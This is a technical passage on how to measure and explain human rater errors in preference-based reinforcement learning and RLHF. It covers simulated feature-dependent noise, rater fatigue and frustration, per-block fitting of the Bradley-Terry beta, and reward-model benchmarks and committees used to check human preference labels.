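Some errors come from what the clips look like. Raters may mistake fast legs for a fast robot, or miss a small ball that decides which clip is better. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes several ways to simulate such errors. One makes a flipped preference more likely when two clips are similar. Another depends on the forces at the robot's joints, since large changes in force can make movement look unstable. A third flips the preference for pairs of clips that the reward model scores most closely.

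Simulated robots were trained on sets of answers in which 10% to 40% had these errors. One training method, RIME, is designed to find and remove wrong answers. In some settings RIME did significantly worse with the feature-related errors than with uniform random flips, and in most settings methods without denoising did better than RIME.

Random flips contradict the pattern in the remaining answers, so a filter can detect them. Errors tied to a feature form a pattern that the reward model may learn as part of the task. The filter can then keep the wrong answers and remove correct ones that don't fit that pattern. This doesn't happen with every feature. For Walker, errors based on joint forces were easier to handle than random flips.

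Programs and language models, not people, made the errors in these experiments, and some of the rules produce more errors than human confusion would. In one version of the similarity rule, the chance of a flip rises to 100% for nearly identical clips, whereas a person who can't see a difference would guess and be right half the time.

To look for such errors in real answers, the experimenter can add a feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

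P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βD + wF)))

D is A's lead in true return, F is its lead in the feature, and w is the weight that raters give to the feature beyond its effect on the return. If w is zero, the feature doesn't mislead them. Suppose the feature is leg speed, beta is 1 and w is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1 unit of return but its legs are 3 units slower, the rater picks A, the better option, only 38% of the time. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of w more precise but doesn't make the raters less biased.

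An experimenter who tests 20 irrelevant features should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level. They should therefore choose the features using half the pairs and test them on the other half.

### Disagreement on more than half the pairs

Independent mistakes by a rater who is trying to follow the reward can only raise the expected error rate towards 50%, the rate for a coin toss. A program could exceed that rate only by reversing more than half of the correct answers. Yang and colleagues describe the disagreement between human labels and the true reward in their two pen datasets as noise, although the rates are 60% and 55%.

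In a small sample, random guesses can be wrong more than half the time by chance. With 100 independent guesses, there is an 18% chance of at least 55 errors and a 3% chance of at least 60. With 1,000 guesses, the chance of an error rate of at least 55% is only about 0.1%. These figures assume that the labels are independent, but labels from one rater or from overlapping clips may not be.

Ties are a simple possible explanation for a disagreement rate above 50%. If raters called 20% of pairs equal and guessed on the rest, and every tie was counted as a disagreement, the rate would be 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. With 10% ties, it would be 55%. The first step is to recalculate the rate without ties.

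If the rate stays above one half, the experimenter should check for a processing error that swapped the two clips. A swap makes a rater who is right 60% of the time appear to be wrong 60% of the time. Errors would then be most common on the pairs with the largest differences in return, where people are normally most reliable. The experimenter can watch a few of these pairs to see whether the labels are obviously backwards.

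The remaining possibility is that people judged by something that often conflicts with the experimenter's calculated reward. This is plausible even for people who know the reward. In the first delivery experiment, the control group disagreed with the higher return on 51.4% of pairs, although they had passed a test on the rules. In the pen task, raters might care how steadily the hand holds the pen or whether the pen is about to drop, while the reward depends only on the pen's position during the clip.

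Two checks can detect a shared criterion before anyone knows what it is. The first is to have a second group label the same pairs. If two people are each wrong 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs, because both are wrong on 36% and both are right on 16%. Much higher agreement means they are responding to the same thing. The second is to train a reward model on some of the human labels and test how well it predicts the rest. If the labels were the true reward with a random 60% of answers reversed, no model could predict more than 60% of them correctly on average. Higher accuracy would show that the errors have a pattern.

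Neither check can show whether the raters or the reward function is at fault. To find out, the experimenter has to watch the clips on which raters consistently disagree with the reward function and ask them for their reasons. For example, if raters prefer a hand that holds the pen securely and the reward function ignores this, the reward function is a poor standard for judging their answers.

| Cause | Sign in the answers | Test |
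|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Majority votes become more accurate as raters are added | Compare votes of 1, 3, 5 and 19 raters on the common pairs |
| Raters judge decisions instead of return | Errors cluster on clips that end in a promising or dangerous position | Score the answers with a second oracle labeller that uses segment regret |
| Raters underrate or overrate the agent | They are too cautious or too bold on risky pairs where nothing goes wrong | Show half of them a fair sample of the agent's behaviour |
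| Raters misunderstand the environment | The same bias appears in comparisons, corrections and interventions | Explain the true rule to half of them and repeat some questions |
| A feature of the clips misleads raters | Errors follow that feature among pairs with equal differences in return | Estimate its weight w on pairs not used to choose it |
| The count treats ties as errors | The error rate drops when the experimenter leaves out undecided answers | Report decided and undecided answers separately |
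| The data has left and right swapped | Errors are most common on the easiest pairs | Watch some of those pairs and score the labels again in reverse |
| The reward function omits something people value | Raters agree with one another but not with the reward | Watch the disputed clips and ask raters for their reasons |

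## Measuring frustration, fatigue and effort in raters

A rater who compares clips carefully at the start of a session may be bored after ten minutes, tired after twenty, or annoyed with a robot that keeps making the same mistake. Fitting one error rate to the whole session hides these changes and makes poor ratings in the last ten minutes look like a general lack of ability.

### How a rater's state could change the answers

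A tired rater may simply look less carefully and make more random mistakes, most of which average out.

Tiredness could also change what a rater prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this possibility for language models by letting the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state. The effects of different states act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. But if a common state pushes answers in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, even when raters work independently.

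Suppose two clips have equal returns but one looks steadier. Rested raters pick each clip half the time, while tired raters treat the steadier clip's return as 1 unit higher and pick it 73% of the time. If a third of the answers come from tired raters, the steadier clip is chosen in 58% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.3 units higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no data yet. They point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task, so the hypothesis is hard to test with existing data.

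The direct evidence about hard pairs and unresponsive agents comes from very few people. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people teach a robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Some gave star ratings to single attempts and others compared pairs. In interviews, three of those who compared pairs blamed their mistakes on movements that were too similar. One star rater had given strict ratings to make the robot change its movement, and complained that it didn't. Participants had not been told that the robot updated its movement only after every ten attempts.

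Researchers often propose fatigue as a possible explanation after seeing their results. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people who learned to judge by segment regret in the delivery game were no more likely than the control group to do so in the spaceship game. The researchers suggest that learning two games and a difficult rule had tired them. They asked participants how hard it was to stay focused but present fatigue only as a hypothesis.

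### Questionnaires, response times and skipped questions

The best-known workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Its frustration question is "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?" This combines five feelings and leaves out boredom, so a bored rater can truthfully give a low score. People may also be reluctant to complain, and Hindemith and colleagues suspect that this explains the low workload scores in their study.

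A second task can measure effort without relying on people's own reports. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons asked 144 people to press a key whenever a circle turned pink while they gave feedback on moon landings or image captions. A slow reaction suggests the main task is taking up most of the person's attention. Participants gave feedback in four ways: demonstrating, giving a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of a clip or image.

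Participants rated marking as the most frustrating and mentally demanding format in both tasks. But in the caption task they reacted to the circle fastest while marking. Koppol and colleagues suggest that marking took longer and so gave people more opportunities to respond. Ratings and reaction times therefore can't substitute for each other as measures of effort. The study judged performance by completion time and confidence, so it doesn't link frustration to errors measured against a known reward. Five questions per format are also too few to show much about fatigue.

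Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people comparing text or audio responses became faster during the session, and calls this a practice effect. A rater who has stopped paying attention would also speed up. Practice is the more likely explanation if accuracy on known-reward questions stays the same, and inattention if it drops.

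Long runs of identical answers are another warning sign. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Their average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in a training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two of them produced more runs of at least five from the fifth batch onward, when agreement between the annotators also fell most steeply. There were no known correct labels, so the later labels may have been just as accurate.

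Runs of same-side answers are easier to interpret in a test with clips, because the experimenter can randomize which clip appears on the left. The average run should then be two answers long. If a rater repeated the previous answer without looking on 20% of questions, the average run would be 2.5 answers long. Over the small study's 210 questions, that rater would switch sides about 84 times instead of 105, a gap about three times the normal chance variation. In a single block of 70 questions, the gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

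When raters start skipping more questions, they may be giving up, or they may have learned which questions they can't answer, as in one of the robot studies below. The experimenter should check whether the extra skips are only on close pairs, where skipping is reasonable, or also on easy ones.

### Reported workload and the quality of feedback

White and colleagues gave their 20 participants a short questionnaire after each 30-minute session that included the NASA-TLX question about frustration. Participants found comparing clips more demanding and discouraging than rating single clips, though they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The researchers didn't test whether more frustrated participants made more errors, as measured by the known reward, and they left the effects of fatigue and attention on consistency to future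 work.

The ball-and-cup study came closer to linking workload with the quality of feedback. Average workload was 1.91 out of 5 for star ratings and 2.06 for comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But robots trained on comparisons first caught the ball after 19 attempts on average, while those trained on star ratings took 36.

Hindemith and colleagues had used a different learning algorithm for each kind of feedback, so they repeated the experiment with a known reward, the distance between the ball and the cup, which they measured with cameras.

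| Source of feedback | Successful attempts, star-rating algorithm | Successful attempts, comparison algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras | 25% | 19% |

The star-rating algorithm had the higher success rate with the cameras, so the algorithm doesn't explain why people got better results with comparisons. People seem to have given better feedback in comparisons without finding them any easier. But the study compared groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who reported the highest workload gave the worst feedback.

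Ease of use can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that participants in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues found the group interface more efficient but harder to use than single comparisons. They made slightly fewer errors with the group interface, though on different pairs, so an experimenter shouldn't choose an interface on comfort alone.

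### A robot that questions its teacher

Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, watched 20 people teach a robot two tasks. In the first, the robot had to pour the right ingredients into a bowl. Participants could suggest its next action in one mode, but in the other they could only reject its proposals and rate each action afterwards. The median time for ten attempts was 1,041 seconds with suggestions and 1,668 without. The researchers noticed that some participants became bored and distracted when the interaction slowed down and they couldn't propose actions.

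Some participants also let the robot's slowness affect their ratings. One gave a bad rating to the correct action whenever the robot had first proposed a wrong one, and the robot learned poorly as a result. Irritation could explain this, but so could confusion about what to rate, since the researchers found that people had more trouble understanding feedback than suggestions.

In the second task, the robot had to sort objects by weight, which participants couldn't see. Around the tenth of 20 attempts, the robot began to question their suggestions and propose alternatives, which they could overrule. Eight people accepted every alternative and six refused more than 60% of them. One participant wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". Participants did the task twice, and the median number of "I don't know" answers about which box to use rose from 5 in the first round to 11.5 in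 the second. The rise was not statistically significant, but "I don't know" was a sensible answer when participants couldn't work out the rule.

Participants felt less helpful and less needed in the sorting task than in the first task, but everyone did the sorting second, so tiredness may have contributed. Koert and colleagues documented boredom and complaints but reported no frustration score. They also didn't measure how each person's errors changed with their mood, or relate frustration to error against a known reward. They cite Judah and colleagues, who found that people can get annoyed when a learning algorithm doesn't respond directly to their feedback.

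### Lasting differences between raters

Some raters may be less accurate than others even when rested and calm. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 people in the atrium of a university building and asked about their education, personality, teaching, trust in robots and experience with them. Participants then watched a simulated robot assemble a nut and prepare coffee, and rated it on a five-point scale after every 30 actions.

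On average, the ratings agreed with a reference reward 52% of the time on whether the behaviour was good, neutral or bad. This accuracy correlated at 0.25 with raters' experience with robots and at 0.16 with their educational background. With 46 people, the 95% interval for the correlation with robot experience runs from about −0.04 to 0.50, so there may be no relationship. The reference was an estimate the researchers inferred from expert demonstrations, not a true reward, so some apparent rater errors may have been errors in the reference.

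Fang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 56% when it received people's questionnaire answers as well as the reference reward. But they split the data by rating, so the same people appeared in the training and test sets. The model could have used the answers to identify individuals and learn their rating habits. Testing it on people outside the training set would show whether the characteristics themselves help predict ratings. The study didn't measure frustration or fatigue, so it can't link either to error.

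### Fitting beta to each block of questions

An experimenter can test whether raters get worse during a session by fitting a separate beta to each block of questions. For example, Carla and David might each answer 100 questions in their first block and 100 in their last.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Carla: difference in return | 2 | 1 |
| Carla: correct answers | 88 | 73 |
| Carla: fitted beta | 1.00 | 0.99 |
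| David: difference in return | 2 | 2 |
| David: correct answers | 88 | 73 |
| David: fitted beta | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Carla and David both lose 15 points of accuracy. Carla's questions became harder as the agent improved, and her beta shows that she judged them as well as before. David's questions stayed equally hard, so his judgement got worse. The drop in his beta is 2.6 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. With 30 questions per block, the same drop would be only 1.4 times the standard error.

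Beta corrects for difficulty only if the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. A rater like Ben, who is right 80% of the time regardless of difficulty, would have a beta of 0.69 on the easier questions and 1.39 on the harder ones, so he would appear to improve as the questions got harder.

The safer design therefore keeps the difficulty constant, as the small study does with its common pairs. With 20 raters, each block has 600 answers to common pairs, enough to detect a drop of about 5 points in the group's average accuracy. If the agent learns during the session, the experimenter can insert a few recorded pairs from each band after every round. People guided the walking robot less well than the oracle labeller did late in training, and recorded pairs could have shown whether the raters had changed or only the clips.

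A break is another way to check whether a rater's errors come from fatigue or from clips that are hard to tell apart, because rest can reduce only the errors caused by fatigue. It can also reveal fatigue that was hidden by practice. If a rater's accuracy stays level through a long block but jumps after a rest, the rater was probably getting tired while also learning.

### Linking frustration to errors

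In the small study, the experimenter can also ask the frustration question after each block, then test whether the raters whose frustration rose most also lost the most accuracy. Comparing each rater's changes, instead of their raw scores, removes lasting differences between raters, such as a habit of giving high scores on questionnaires.

Twenty raters are too few for this test. With 30 common pairs per block, the measured change in one rater's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points. If the real changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, this noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.26. A study would need about 115 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Adding more known-reward questions to each block would reduce the number of raters needed, but the longer session could add to raters' fatigue.

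Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that frustration causes errors, since confusing questions can cause both. Deliberately varying frustration gives better evidence. *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction* describes a study of collaboration, not training feedback, in which researchers randomly assigned 30 people to a frustrating or non-frustrating session with robots that an experimenter secretly controlled. A feedback study could show all raters the same clips but add a delay before each question for half of them. Showing half of them an agent that never improves would be a less clean test, because it might also lower their expectations of the agent.

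### Showing raters how well they are doing

Metz and colleagues proposed that RLHF-Blender show users a running estimate of their feedback's quality. This might help raters notice that they have misunderstood the task and might keep them interested. Koert and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which sharing information such as the robot's uncertainty increased people's engagement. A quality score is riskier, though, because raters can change their answers to raise it.

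If raters see a score that is based on a known reward and changes after every answer, they can work out which answers were right. They may become more accurate, but the test then measures how well they learn from corrections, and its results no longer apply to ordinary use, where there is no known reward to correct them. If the score instead measures agreement with the current reward model, raters can raise it by repeating the model's mistakes. Kompatscher and colleagues did not show users the predicted rewards, so that users would concentrate on their own preferences.

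A running score can also mislead raters by chance. After 30 questions, someone with a true accuracy of 80% has about a one in ten chance of seeing a score below 70% or above 90%. A careful rater with an unlucky score might abandon a good way of judging, and one with a high score might start skipping hard pairs to protect it.

To measure unaided judgement, the experimenter should hide the score until the session is over. To test whether the display helps, the experimenter can show it to a random half of the raters, then give everyone a final block of new pairs without it. If the raters who saw the score are more accurate only while it is visible, they were probably following the display. If they remain more accurate in the final block, they have learned something about the known reward. The final block should also include a few pairs from a different task with its own known reward, because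 better accuracy there would suggest these raters have become more careful in general.

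## Language models, where the true reward is only partly known

An oracle labeller can calculate how far a running robot has travelled, but no program can calculate how helpful a written answer is. If two people ask what to do on a free afternoon, one may want museums and the other a beach, so an answer that suits one can be useless to the other.

Researchers who want to check human feedback on language models therefore need a substitute for the known reward. They can limit the test to questions with checkable answers, use one or more strong reward models to pick the better response, or compare raters with experts. Checking answers measures only part of what makes a response good. Reward models and experts can evaluate any response, but they also make mistakes.

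### Questions with checkable answers

Maths problems have right answers, and a program can run code against a set of tests. If one response in a pair is right and the other is wrong, the answer key or the tests can replace the oracle labeller.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used such questions in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models. They took prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models wrote 32 responses to each of their prompts, and each test's checker marked the responses right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, partly because a rare right answer may be a lucky guess. This left 2,555 sets of 32 responses. The wrong responses contain language models'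 own mistakes, which may be harder to spot than mistakes a researcher has planted.

PPE also includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. These comparisons have no answer key, so the standard is the voters' opinions.

Seven of PPE's 12 metrics use the votes. The simplest is accuracy, the share of votes the reward model predicts correctly, leaving out ties. Three others measure how well the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and its win rates match those from the votes. The last three measure whether its confidence is justified.

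The other five metrics use the answer key. One is accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong response, and another measures how well the scores separate right from wrong responses across a whole set. The remaining three track how often the response the reward model scores highest is right as the number of responses grows. Suppose 40% of the responses to a prompt are right. With four responses, a random pick is right 40% of the time and a perfect judge finds a right one 87% of the time. A reward model's success rate should be between these two and improve as the number of responses grows. If it starts to drop, the model is overvaluing some kind of wrong response that turns up more often in larger samples. Many reward models showed this pattern on the programming tasks.

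The best reward model picked the right response over a wrong one 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 79% on maths but only 59% on the hardest science questions.

#### The link to results after training

To find out which metrics matter, Frick and colleagues trained the same small language model with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred response in a training pair. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting policies in a blind test with 12,190 votes.

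The best policy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, which on the usual Elo scale means the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The original language model scored 1,178, and four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over it.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall, and up to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Accuracy on the checkable questions also predicted the scores, though less well, and maths was the most useful subject. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no predictive value.

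With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The votes also have a built-in advantage as a predictor, because users of the same site supplied both the votes and the final scores. If those users like a confident style, a reward model that gives it higher scores will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with the vote metrics dropped slightly, and those with the correctness metrics did not change.

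*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between PPE's vote and correctness scores across 17 reward models. Models that predict votes well therefore also tend to identify correct answers. But a more capable model could be better at both predicting votes and checking maths, so the correlation doesn't show that voters recognise right answers.

#### Testing raters with an answer key

PPE tests reward models, and Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would prefer a right answer to a wrong one. An experimenter could test whether ordinary raters share that preference by showing them the same pairs and randomly giving them one or five minutes for each.

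Suppose raters are right 60% of the time with one minute per answer and 80% with five. By the formula for information per answer, each answer carries 0.03 bits at one minute and 0.28 bits at five. The slower answers take five times as long but carry almost ten times as much information, so hurrying the raters would reduce the information collected per hour. Extra time may not be enough, though, since the people who missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries had no time limit.

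A high score on this test would show that raters can recognise wrong answers to this kind of question, but not how well they choose between two right answers or whether they can judge advice, tone or tact. A rater's apparent mistake can also be defensible. For example, a rater who is learning algebra may prefer a clear explanation with a slip in the last line to a correct number with no explanation.

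### A reward model as the true reward

Researchers can also get a known reward for written answers by treating as the truth the scores of a trained reward model, which they call the gold reward model. It can score any response, so they can calculate accuracy and regret much as they would in a simulator.

Wen and colleagues did this with the ten reward models described earlier and found that more accurate models usually led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and normalised return was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 with PPO. With PPO, the policy from the most accurate reward model typically did about as well as if it had always come second among the nine policies.

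To explain the link, they consider a simple case in which the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. It follows from this assumption that when the reward model picks the best of several responses,

normalised return = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

where the angle is in radians and the return is measured as improvement over the initial policy. A reward model with 65% accuracy would achieve 45% of the improvement available from the true reward. At 75% accuracy it would achieve 71%, and at 90% it would achieve 95%.

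Not all the reward models in the experiment followed the pattern that independent noise would produce. With one gold model, true scores hardly fell as the policy was optimised more strongly for the learned reward. With another, they fell for almost every learned reward, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. A likely reason is that some reward models consistently overvalued certain kinds of response.

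Accuracy on one kind of question was also a poor predictor of performance on another. When policies picked the best of several responses, performance on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths questions but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming questions. With PPO, even accuracy on maths questions hardly predicted performance on maths (a correlation of 0.15). If the same is true of human feedback, raters' success on checkable questions may be a poor predictor of how useful their answers to open-ended questions will be for training.

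Wen and colleagues also tried to make accuracy a better predictor by using five responses per prompt instead of two, but this raised the correlations by only a few hundredths. With a fixed budget for noisy comparisons, the extra responses made no significant difference to predictions for PPO.

These experiments validate a training method, assuming that the gold model's rewards match human preferences. They can't measure the errors of human raters, because the disagreements came from randomly flipped labels.

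### A committee of reward models as the judge of human answers

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) reversed the method and used reward models to check human preferences. They used Anthropic-HH, a popular dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Eight reward models that had scored well on the RewardBench benchmark voted on each pair of responses.

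| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Helpful part | Harmless part | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that over 25% of the labels may be unreliable, because fewer than half of the committee agreed with them. They then took 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three people judge them again. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they had to explain their choices.

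The researchers looked for causes in three kinds of problem cases. The first column of figures covers pairs where no reward model matched the original label and most of the new annotators also rejected it.

| Source of unreliability | Label rejected by committee and annotators | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
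| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses made harmful suggestions | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both were wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some of the mistakes are obvious. For example, one person asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. But clear mistakes in the group with no agreement can account for at most 64% of 7.1%, or about 4.5% of the whole dataset, which is far less than 25%.

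#### Human error or the committee's bias

The eight reward models unanimously rejected 7.1% of the labels. Independent mistakes can't explain this, because even if each model were wrong 40% of the time, all eight would wrongly reject a correct label only 0.07% of the time. Either the labels were wrong or the reward models shared a bias.

The committee members could plausibly share a bias, because such models often learn from similar data. One member, ArmoRM, was also tested in PPE, where it picked the right answer over a wrong one only 61% of the time. Among the strong reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training. Yeh and colleagues used RewardBench to choose the committee, and they acknowledge that its members may not match people's true preferences.

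The new annotators' judgements are better evidence of human error than the committee's votes. These annotators preferred the originally chosen response more often as the committee's support for it rose, so the votes reflect something that people also recognise. Where the committee split, disagreement is much weaker evidence that the original rater was wrong. The reward models had to choose one response even when both were bad, which was especially common in the harmless part.

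A stronger check would be to have new raters label pairs from every group without seeing the original label or the committee's votes. The experimenter could mix in pairs with checkable answers to measure how often the committee is wrong. If the new raters agree with the original raters where the committee unanimously disagrees, the committee is probably biased.

#### The gain from cleaning

Yeh and colleagues used their analysis to clean the data. They reversed the labels that none of the eight reward models agreed with, and removed the pairs in the harmless part where only one to three models agreed with the label. They then trained one language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data.

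GPT-4o judged the models' responses to 100 prompts by comparing them. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. With three other training methods, it won or tied 71% to 73% of the time. Counting ties inflates these figures. If two identical models tied on 30% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 65% of the time.

Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model had its own test set, and the researchers had changed labels in the cleaned one to match the committee. A separate reward model also scored the cleaned version higher. Cleaning helped according to automatic judges, but people might not see the same improvement.

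### Agreement with experts

Before strong reward models were available, researchers often used their own judgement as the standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible in the researchers' own opinion. They hired labellers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Relying on labellers required care, because those in an earlier project had been satisfied with summaries that its researchers considered poor.

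The researchers trained each labeller on a shared set of comparisons, explained their own choices, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance).

The 73% agreement rate also limits how well any rater can score against the researchers. If two researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 73% agreement means that each is right 84% of the time. A rater who never made a mistake would then agree with each researcher only 84% of the time, and an experimenter who treated the researchers' judgments as the truth would record a 16% error rate for that rater.

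The supposed standard is sometimes at fault. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries supplied with them. The researchers checked 20 cases in which this preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. Scoring labellers by whether they chose the reference summary would have marked these sensible answers wrong.

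Agreement with the researchers was also a poor basis for discarding labellers. Yeh and colleagues reported gains from changing or removing particular pairs, which suggests that the individual pair may matter more than the labeller. But the two studies used different data and measures of success, so this is only a guess.

Raters' agreement with experts can show only that the raters apply the experts' standard. This is useful if the experts know something checkable, such as which medicine is safe. For a summary of a stranger's dating problem, the experts' standard is one opinion among several.

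### Answers without a stable preference behind them

All these substitutes assume that raters have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

Using the 15-point test described earlier, they found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items (20%) in PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They also found them in 240 of 673 such pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was.

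Neither rate is a simple error rate. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count, and an appendix reports 55% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people rating only seven pairs of prompts, and the prompts in four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of a child at risk. For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

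The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same prompt and response. They sorted them by probable cause:

- In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for a preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
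- Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- One case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers sorted the cases using their judgement. They included only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Context could also explain some of the gaps. A polite "You're welcome" may deserve a different score after a useful conversation than after a frustrating one.

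Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these causes need different treatment. An answer with no preference behind it should get little or no weight, but if someone forms a preference on the spot, the question should be improved. A standard noise model would treat both kinds of answer as random error around a fixed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this assumption can be reasonable for someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts, but not for someone whose answer depends on irrelevant wording.

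#### Whether inconsistent raters bias the result

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated how much each person's PluriHarms ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. People with below-average variation gave harm scores 13 points higher than the others. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

Another explanation is that scores vary less when someone rates almost everything in a theme near 100 than when someone carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones. The measure would count the careful person as inconsistent. Without a known level of harm for each request, we can't tell whether the stricter or the more lenient group was closer to the truth.

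In the abstract, the researchers say that removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they simulated five-person panels and found that 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent people, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent ones. If the 18.6% includes both sets of changes, removing the inconsistent people alone changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

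### Which lessons carry over from simulated tasks

Most of the procedure for simulated tasks still works when responses have checkable answers. The experimenter can train one reward model on people's choices and control models on labels from the answer key for the same pairs, with and without flipped labels. Comparing these models gives an equivalent error rate for recognising right answers. Difficulty bands are still useful, but the experimenter has to define them differently, for example by how often language models answer the question correctly. The experimenter can also train a new policy on the human choices and test it on new checkable questions.

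Other methods work even without a known true reward. Raters still need a way to mark two responses as equally good or equally bad. Majority votes among increasing numbers of raters can still separate random mistakes from shared tendencies, but the experimenter can't call a shared tendency an error without further evidence.

Measures that depend on the size of the true reward are harder to apply to language models. Fitting beta requires differences in true return, but an answer key only shows whether an answer is right or wrong. A gold reward model gives differences in arbitrary units, and a beta fitted to them reflects both the rater's mistakes and the gold model's. Regret and EPIC distance have the same problem because they are measured against whatever reward the experimenter treats as true.

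These comparisons also assume one reward that everyone accepts. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a direct answer and 40% always prefer a follow-up question, a disagreement that Yeh and colleagues found in their data. If the known reward favoured direct answers, 40% of the raters would be wrong every time, but for a chatbot both groups may be right about what helps them. A single Bradley-Terry reward model would learn to score direct answers 0.41 higher, as if everyone had a weak preference for them, and a policy trained to maximise that score would give everyone direct answers.

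Collecting more answers would only make the 0.41 more precise. Asking each rater the same question again can reveal the split, because each rater would repeat their choice while the group stayed divided. But a rater who has misunderstood the instructions can be just as consistent. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. The experimenter therefore has to ask raters what they meant before deciding whether to fix the instructions or train separate reward models for the two groups.
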